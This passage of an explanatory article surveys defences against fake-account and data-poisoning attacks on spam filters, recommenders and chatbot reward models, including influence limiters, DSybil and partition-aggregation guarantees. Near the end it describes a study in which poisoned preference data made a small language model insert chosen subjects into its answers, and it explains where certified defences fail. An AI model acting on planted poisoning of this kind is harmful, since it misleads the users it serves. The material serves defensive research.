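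This should work well against the invented animal, because a model that has no information about it is unlikely to describe it in answer to a plain question. It should work less well against insecure code, which may already be among the candidates. Nie and colleagues didn't test either case.

Meta reported one failure that a comparison between sources could have caught. For the twelfth version of the model, a reward model based on users' conversations scored the new chatbot above the old one 70.7% of the time, while one based on conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then treated a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. The cause was excessive optimisation, not an attack. A large campaign of false ratings could produce a similar gap, but ratings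 that promoted a false claim about one company would hardly change either average.

Annotators' labels also go out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 was right about 73% of the time on the latest batch in its training data, but only 56% to 58% on the three batches that followed. Meta kept collecting new comparisons, many of them from users' conversations. An attacker can't label those comparisons, but can still influence which conversations the annotators see by flooding the service with prompts on one subject.

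## Is there a limit to what trust scoring can guarantee?

An attacker who floods a chatbot with prompts or outvotes 40 honest spam reporters relies mostly on having many accounts. Researchers usually test defences against particular attackers, and a cleverer one might do better. A mathematical guarantee covers every strategy an attacker could choose, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved several guarantees for user labels and proved that some others are impossible. The evidence consists of proofs, experiments on standard datasets and simulated attacks on recorded votes, not results from live platforms.

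### Counting people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two others belong to different parties when no central authority vouches for identities. The computer can test newcomers itself or rely on accounts it has already accepted, but Douceur proved that an attacker can exploit both methods.

A test of whether accounts belong to different people has to demand something that one person can't do as easily as two, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. If the honest user with the least computing power must be able to pass, an attacker with 1,000 times as much can pass as 1,000 people. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or the attacker can pass it repeatedly with the same computer. CAPTCHAs at sign-up have this weakness, because one person can solve many of them one after another.

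Vouching fails in a similar way. If any ten accepted accounts can vouch for a new one, an attacker with ten accounts can admit as many more as he wants. Even with fewer than ten, he can get 100 identities accepted if 1,000 honest users check newcomers at different times, by showing a different identity to each group of ten.

Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, which have no owner. An email provider or social network decides who gets an account, so it can act as the central authority. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority must give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to do this. In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues note that passport or credit card checks scare users away, and that text-message checks work badly if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts.

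Douceur also warned that designers can overlook their system's dependence on an outside authority. For example, a platform that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. This requirement can make accounts more expensive, but the platform still can't be sure how many people are behind them. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the harm that a given number of accounts can do.

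### Reputation rules and copied networks

Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that compute each account's reputation from a record of who trusts whom. According to Traupman's summary of their result, every *symmetric* rule is open to Sybil attack in theory. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust, not on the accounts' names.

An attacker can match the highest score under a symmetric rule by copying the whole network of ratings. Suppose 1,000 accounts rate one another, and Ann's account has the highest reputation. An attacker opens 1,000 accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the original accounts do. One of his accounts now has the same position in its network as Ann's has in hers, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. Jagabathula and colleagues' worst-case limit on combining labels relies on a similar copy.

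A platform can avoid this result by treating some accounts differently from the start. Cloudmark did this by starting with hand-picked reporters. If accounts can gain trust only through those reporters, the copied network gets none, because nobody they trust has vouched for it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric rules resist Sybils. It also proposes stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

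Rules of this kind can make it useless for fake accounts to praise one another, but they don't stop fake accounts from winning the trust of real people. Defences based on social links can at best limit the number of fake accounts to about the number of links between honest users and the attacker. Yu and colleagues calculate that on a network of a million people, an attacker who hijacks 1,000 accounts with ten links each may get about 10,000 fake accounts past such a defence. That is enough to match the honest votes on an item when 1% of honest users vote on it.

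### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami designed the *influence limiter* in 2007 and summarised it a year later in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They built it for systems that predict how much a person will like an item from other people's ratings. The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the price towards the eventual outcome. For spam reports, it could work like this:

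1. Give each new account a small credit, such as 0.001.
2. Use the votes so far to predict how likely a message is to be spam.
3. When an account votes, work out where the prediction would go if the system trusted the vote completely. Move it only a fraction of the way, equal to the account's credit, up to a maximum of 1.
4. When the truth comes out, compare the error before the vote with the error at the point where the vote was heading. Multiply the difference by the same fraction. Add the result to the account's credit if the vote helped, and subtract it if the vote did harm.

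The error is the squared distance from the truth, with spam counting as 1 and good mail as 0. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and a new account with a credit of 0.001 reports the message as spam. At full weight the report would raise the prediction to 0.9, but the account's low credit means it rises only to 0.5004. If the message turns out to be spam, the error was 0.25 before the vote and would be 0.01 at 0.9, so the account gains 0.001 × 0.24 and its credit rises to 0.00124. If the message is good mail, the error at 0.9 is 0.81, and the credit falls to 0.00044.

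No vote can cost an account more credit than it has, because the fraction is never larger than the credit and the error never changes by more than 1. The credit therefore stays at or above zero, which means that for each account

harm − help ≤ starting credit.

A thousand accounts with trust scores of 0.001 each can do at most 1 unit of net harm in total, however they coordinate. The limiter doesn't need a majority of honest raters. A rater gains the most influence by rating honestly.

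One unit is the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one, and a spammer can succeed with less. If the filter blocks mail above 0.5, moving a spam campaign's score from 0.6 to 0.4 uses only 0.2 units. A thousand new accounts voting "not spam" could lower a campaign's score from 0.6 to 0.22 and get it delivered. Sixty accounts could lower it only to 0.57, so the attack in the earlier example would fail.

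The limit also rises with the number of accounts. If the starting credit stays the same, 10,000 accounts can do 10 units of harm. At the illustrative prices used earlier, each unit would cost the attacker $100 if accounts cost ten cents each, or $5,000 if they cost five dollars each.

The limit is on harm minus help, so accounts that have been useful can do more harm later. This offers some protection against attackers who earn trust in order to abuse it, since they have to help first. But under rules like those of Zheleva and colleagues, a spammer can build up credit by reporting his own junk mail.

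### When the truth comes late or never

In Resnick and Sami's setting, the person who receives a recommendation later rates the item, and that rating serves as the truth about it. But most email recipients never label a message, and moderators check few campaigns. An account loses no credit for false votes on campaigns that nobody checks, so the harm there has no limit. If a platform checked a random 1% of campaigns, the expected harm from the 1,000 accounts could reach about 100 units instead of 1.

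Delay causes a similar problem. An account that votes on 50 campaigns before the first result arrives can risk the same credit 50 times. The platform could treat the credit at risk as a deposit and return it only after a check, but honest reporters would then have less influence while they waited.

Resnick and Sami count only the immediate change in a prediction and leave the effect on later predictions to future work. Those later effects are the main danger with a trained model. Resnick and Sami's guarantee is therefore better suited to a score that combines votes than to a model that learns from them.

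### The cost to honest newcomers

A low starting credit also limits the influence of honest newcomers. If 40 of them report the campaign in the example, they move the prediction only from 0.6 to 0.62. Each correct report like the one above raises an account's credit by 24%, so a reporter who is always right needs 33 reports to get from 0.001 to 1. A reporter who is right 90% of the time needs about 62.

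To keep the same limit of 1 unit against a million accounts, the platform would have to start each account at 0.000001. The waits would then rise to 65 and about 124 reports, so a thousandfold increase in accounts only doubles the wait. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n* / *c*), where *n* is the number of fake accounts and *c* is the total harm allowed.

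Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because some accounts that guess at random will look like experts. If a million accounts guess, about 1,000 of them will get their first ten votes right. With a billion accounts, about 1,000 will get their first 20 right. A platform can't distinguish these accounts from honest experts without seeing more votes, so it has to limit the influence of both. Against an unlimited number of fake accounts, it would have to ignore honest raters forever, so they concluded that no useful recommender can resist such an attack.

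### DSybil

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because DSybil's guarantee depends on a limit to how many fake accounts vote on any one item, and it allows losses to grow slowly with that number.

DSybil recommends things such as news stories or shared files, and keeps separate trust scores for each user. For a user called Alice, every other account starts at zero. DSybil looks for an item whose voters have enough combined trust to pass a threshold. If it finds one, it recommends that item, and otherwise it picks one at random. Alice then says whether the item was good:

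- If it was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If it was good and had passed the threshold, nobody's trust changes.
- If it was good but had not passed the threshold, DSybil divides a fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.

The second rule stops attackers from gaining trust by voting for items that Alice's trusted voters have already found. Under the third, a billion fake accounts get no more starting trust in total than ten would. The extra accounts leave less for honest voters, but doubling quickly makes up the difference. If 1,000 accounts share starting trust equal to half the threshold, each needs 11 doublings to reach the threshold alone. If 10 billion accounts share it, each needs 35.

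Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

(1 + 2*p*) / (*p* × *f*) × *D* × log₂(4(*W* + *M*)),

with the logarithm rounded up. Here *p* is the smallest share of good items in any batch that Alice chooses from. *D* is the number of honest people with similar taste whose votes cover a share *f* of the good items. *W* and *M* are the largest numbers of honest and fake voters on one item. If half the items are good, five people cover 60% of them, and 10 billion fake accounts vote on each item, the limit is about 1,200 bad recommendations, however long Alice uses the system. *D* tends to be small on real services because a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes.

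One study simulated an attack on a year of recorded votes from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Each story had an average of 1,239 honest voters and up to 10 billion fake ones. About 12% of recommendations were bad, but this fell to about 6% for users who had joined a day before the attack began and to 4% for those who had joined a month before.

To limit an attacker to 10 billion fake votes per item, the platform could make each voting account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. One computer can solve about 10,000 puzzles in a week, so the attacker would need a million computers to reach that limit.

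These results depend on Alice choosing many items and saying whether each one was good. Yu and colleagues have in mind someone who reads perhaps 20 stories a day. A person who reports two emails a month would take 50 years to report 1,200. DSybil also has to find only some good items, whereas a spam filter has to judge every message. A platform could use DSybil's rules for its own trust scores, but the proof would no longer apply if it merged everyone's feedback into one training set, because attackers could supply some of that feedback.

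### A few checks when most raters are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how well a platform can pick out the best items when reliable raters are in the minority. The other raters may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The platform assigns items to raters at random, collects their ratings, and judges a few items itself.

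The method looks for large groups of raters who agree. Reliable raters should form one such group. If they make up 40% of all raters, at most two separate groups can be that large, and if they make up 20%, at most five can. The platform then uses its own ratings to decide which group to believe. Two raters will rarely have rated the same items, so the method can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates a table of everyone's preferences, under a constraint that favours tables in which many raters share the same preferences.

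When fewer than half the raters are reliable, the platform needs its own ratings. Without them, attackers could mirror the reliable group, as in Jagabathula and colleagues' worst case.

If *α* is the share of reliable raters, *β* the share of items to select, and *ε* the acceptable loss in average quality, the work needed grows roughly as

ratings per rater: 1 / (*β* × *α*³ × *ε*⁴)

platform's own ratings: log(1 / (*α* × *β* × *ε*)) / (*β* × *ε*²).

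When there are as many raters as items, neither amount depends on how many there are, so a platform could double in size without checking any more items itself.

The number of ratings needed can still be enormous. If 40% of raters are reliable, half the items are to be selected and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the formulas give about 780 ratings by the platform and 312,500 by each rater. The theorem leaves out constant multipliers, so these aren't exact requirements. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for each rater is probably higher than necessary, while the platform's number is close to the minimum. Moderators could manage 780 ratings, but ordinary users won't supply hundreds of thousands each.

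Spam reporters also choose what to report, whereas the proof requires random assignment. X's requests for ratings come closer to random assignment, to the extent that X chooses raters at random. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the proof assumes that reliable raters err independently.

The guarantee also covers average quality, not any particular item. If a platform selects 5,000 campaigns as good mail, an acceptable loss of 0.1 allows up to 500 of them to be spam, so one spammer's campaign could easily be among them.

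### Splitting accounts among 250 models

A different kind of guarantee protects a trained model's individual predictions. Levine and Feizi (*Deep Partition Aggregation*, 2020) split the training data into parts, trained one model on each, and let the models vote. They assigned each example to a part using a fixed calculation on the example itself, so adding or removing one example could affect only one model.

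Their guarantee is stated in terms of training examples, but a platform can extend it to accounts by using a fixed calculation on the account's identifier to choose which model receives its labels. All of an account's labels then go to the same model, however many it sends. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives a general condition that supports this extension: the part an object belongs to must not depend on the value of any other object.

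Each attacking account can change at most one model's vote. If 170 of 250 models call a message spam and 80 call it good, an attacker with 44 accounts could at best reduce the result to 126 against 124. With 45, the attacker could force a tie, which the platform's rule for ties would decide. In general, overturning a result takes at least half as many accounts as the difference in votes between the two sides.

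The count is for the worst case, in which a single account completely controls the model it reaches and the attacker can choose which models his accounts reach. If a secret key assigns accounts to models instead, some of his accounts will reach the same model as another or one that already favours him. He would then need about 77 accounts on average to reach 45 different models that had called the message spam.

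Even a unanimous result from 250 models cannot withstand more than 125 accounts, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker with 1,000. To withstand 1,000 accounts, the platform would need at least 2,000 models, each with an eighth as much data. At five dollars per account, an attacker could overturn the 170 to 80 result with 45 accounts for as little as $225.

### Smaller training sets and lower accuracy

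Levine and Feizi tested the method on standard image datasets, where they could calculate the guarantee without running an attack. The last column of this table gives the attack size at which half the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly. All the figures are for CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
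| Images and labels | 50 | 70.16% | 9 images |
| Images and labels | 250 | 55.65% | 5 images |
| Images and labels | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 labels |
| Labels only | 250 | 90.33% | 124 labels |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 labels |

In the first version, each of the 250 models learned from about 200 images, and a single model was right only 35% of the time. When the attacker could change only labels, every model could first train on all 50,000 images without labels, then use its own labels only to match what it had learned to class names. Single models were then right 86% of the time and usually agreed.

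A spammer writes the messages as well as casting false votes, so the better figures for attacks on labels alone don't apply directly. A platform might come close to those figures by starting from a text model that someone else trained on other data, provided the attacker hadn't poisoned that model too.

A spammer can also influence models without using his own accounts. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the harmful messages were correctly labeled as spam. If honest recipients across the service report such messages, the messages enter all 250 parts of the data, and a guarantee based on the number of dishonest reporters gives no protection.

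Splitting the data also spreads honest labels thinly across the models. In the example, 40 honest spam reports would reach only about 37 of the 250 models. The other 213 would have to recognise the campaign from similar mail. If it is a new kind of spam, most of them may classify it as good. The guarantee would then protect a wrong verdict, because it ensures only that a limited number of accounts didn't determine the result.

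Trust scores can also break the guarantee. If a platform weights labels by scores calculated from everyone's votes, one account can change the weights of labels in other parts and affect many models. To keep the guarantee, the platform would have to calculate scores separately within each part, which leaves less evidence for each score, or use scores that other reporters can't influence.

### Stronger guarantees and a test on chatbots

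*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by using each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least *n* clean examples to get a case right, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N* / *n* poisoned ones. If this is true, splitting the data among models that learn from the fewest examples is already close to the best possible defence. The conjecture is unproved in general, but it suggests that operators would gain more from better models than from better voting rules.

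*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one false label controls a whole model, and uses those numbers in the guarantee for the vote. If changing any model's verdict took ten false labels, overturning a 170-to-80 vote would take about 450. With a cap of five labels per account, the attacker would need 90 accounts instead of 45.

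The paper found that when the individual models were robust, splitting the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. This would help a platform with few honest labels per item, because each model would see more of them. But the exact calculation applies to sufficiently wide neural networks, and the paper calls for similar methods for networks of ordinary width.

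Researchers have also tried splitting the preference data used to train chatbots. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of the preferences to make OLMo-1B, a small language model, insert a chosen subject into its answers. When one model learned from all the data, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time for Donald Trump and 24.3% for Starbucks. When 20 models learned from separate parts of the data and voted on each piece of text, those rates fell to 1.49% and 1.56%.

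These figures come from the less random of two settings for choosing text, and the reductions were similarly large in the other. They measure splitting against only one existing attack, and the mathematical guarantees are weaker. The attacker also didn't adapt to the split, for example by placing enough false preferences in more than half of the parts. An operator using this defence would have to run 20 models for every piece of text, which could be a serious expense for a large chatbot.
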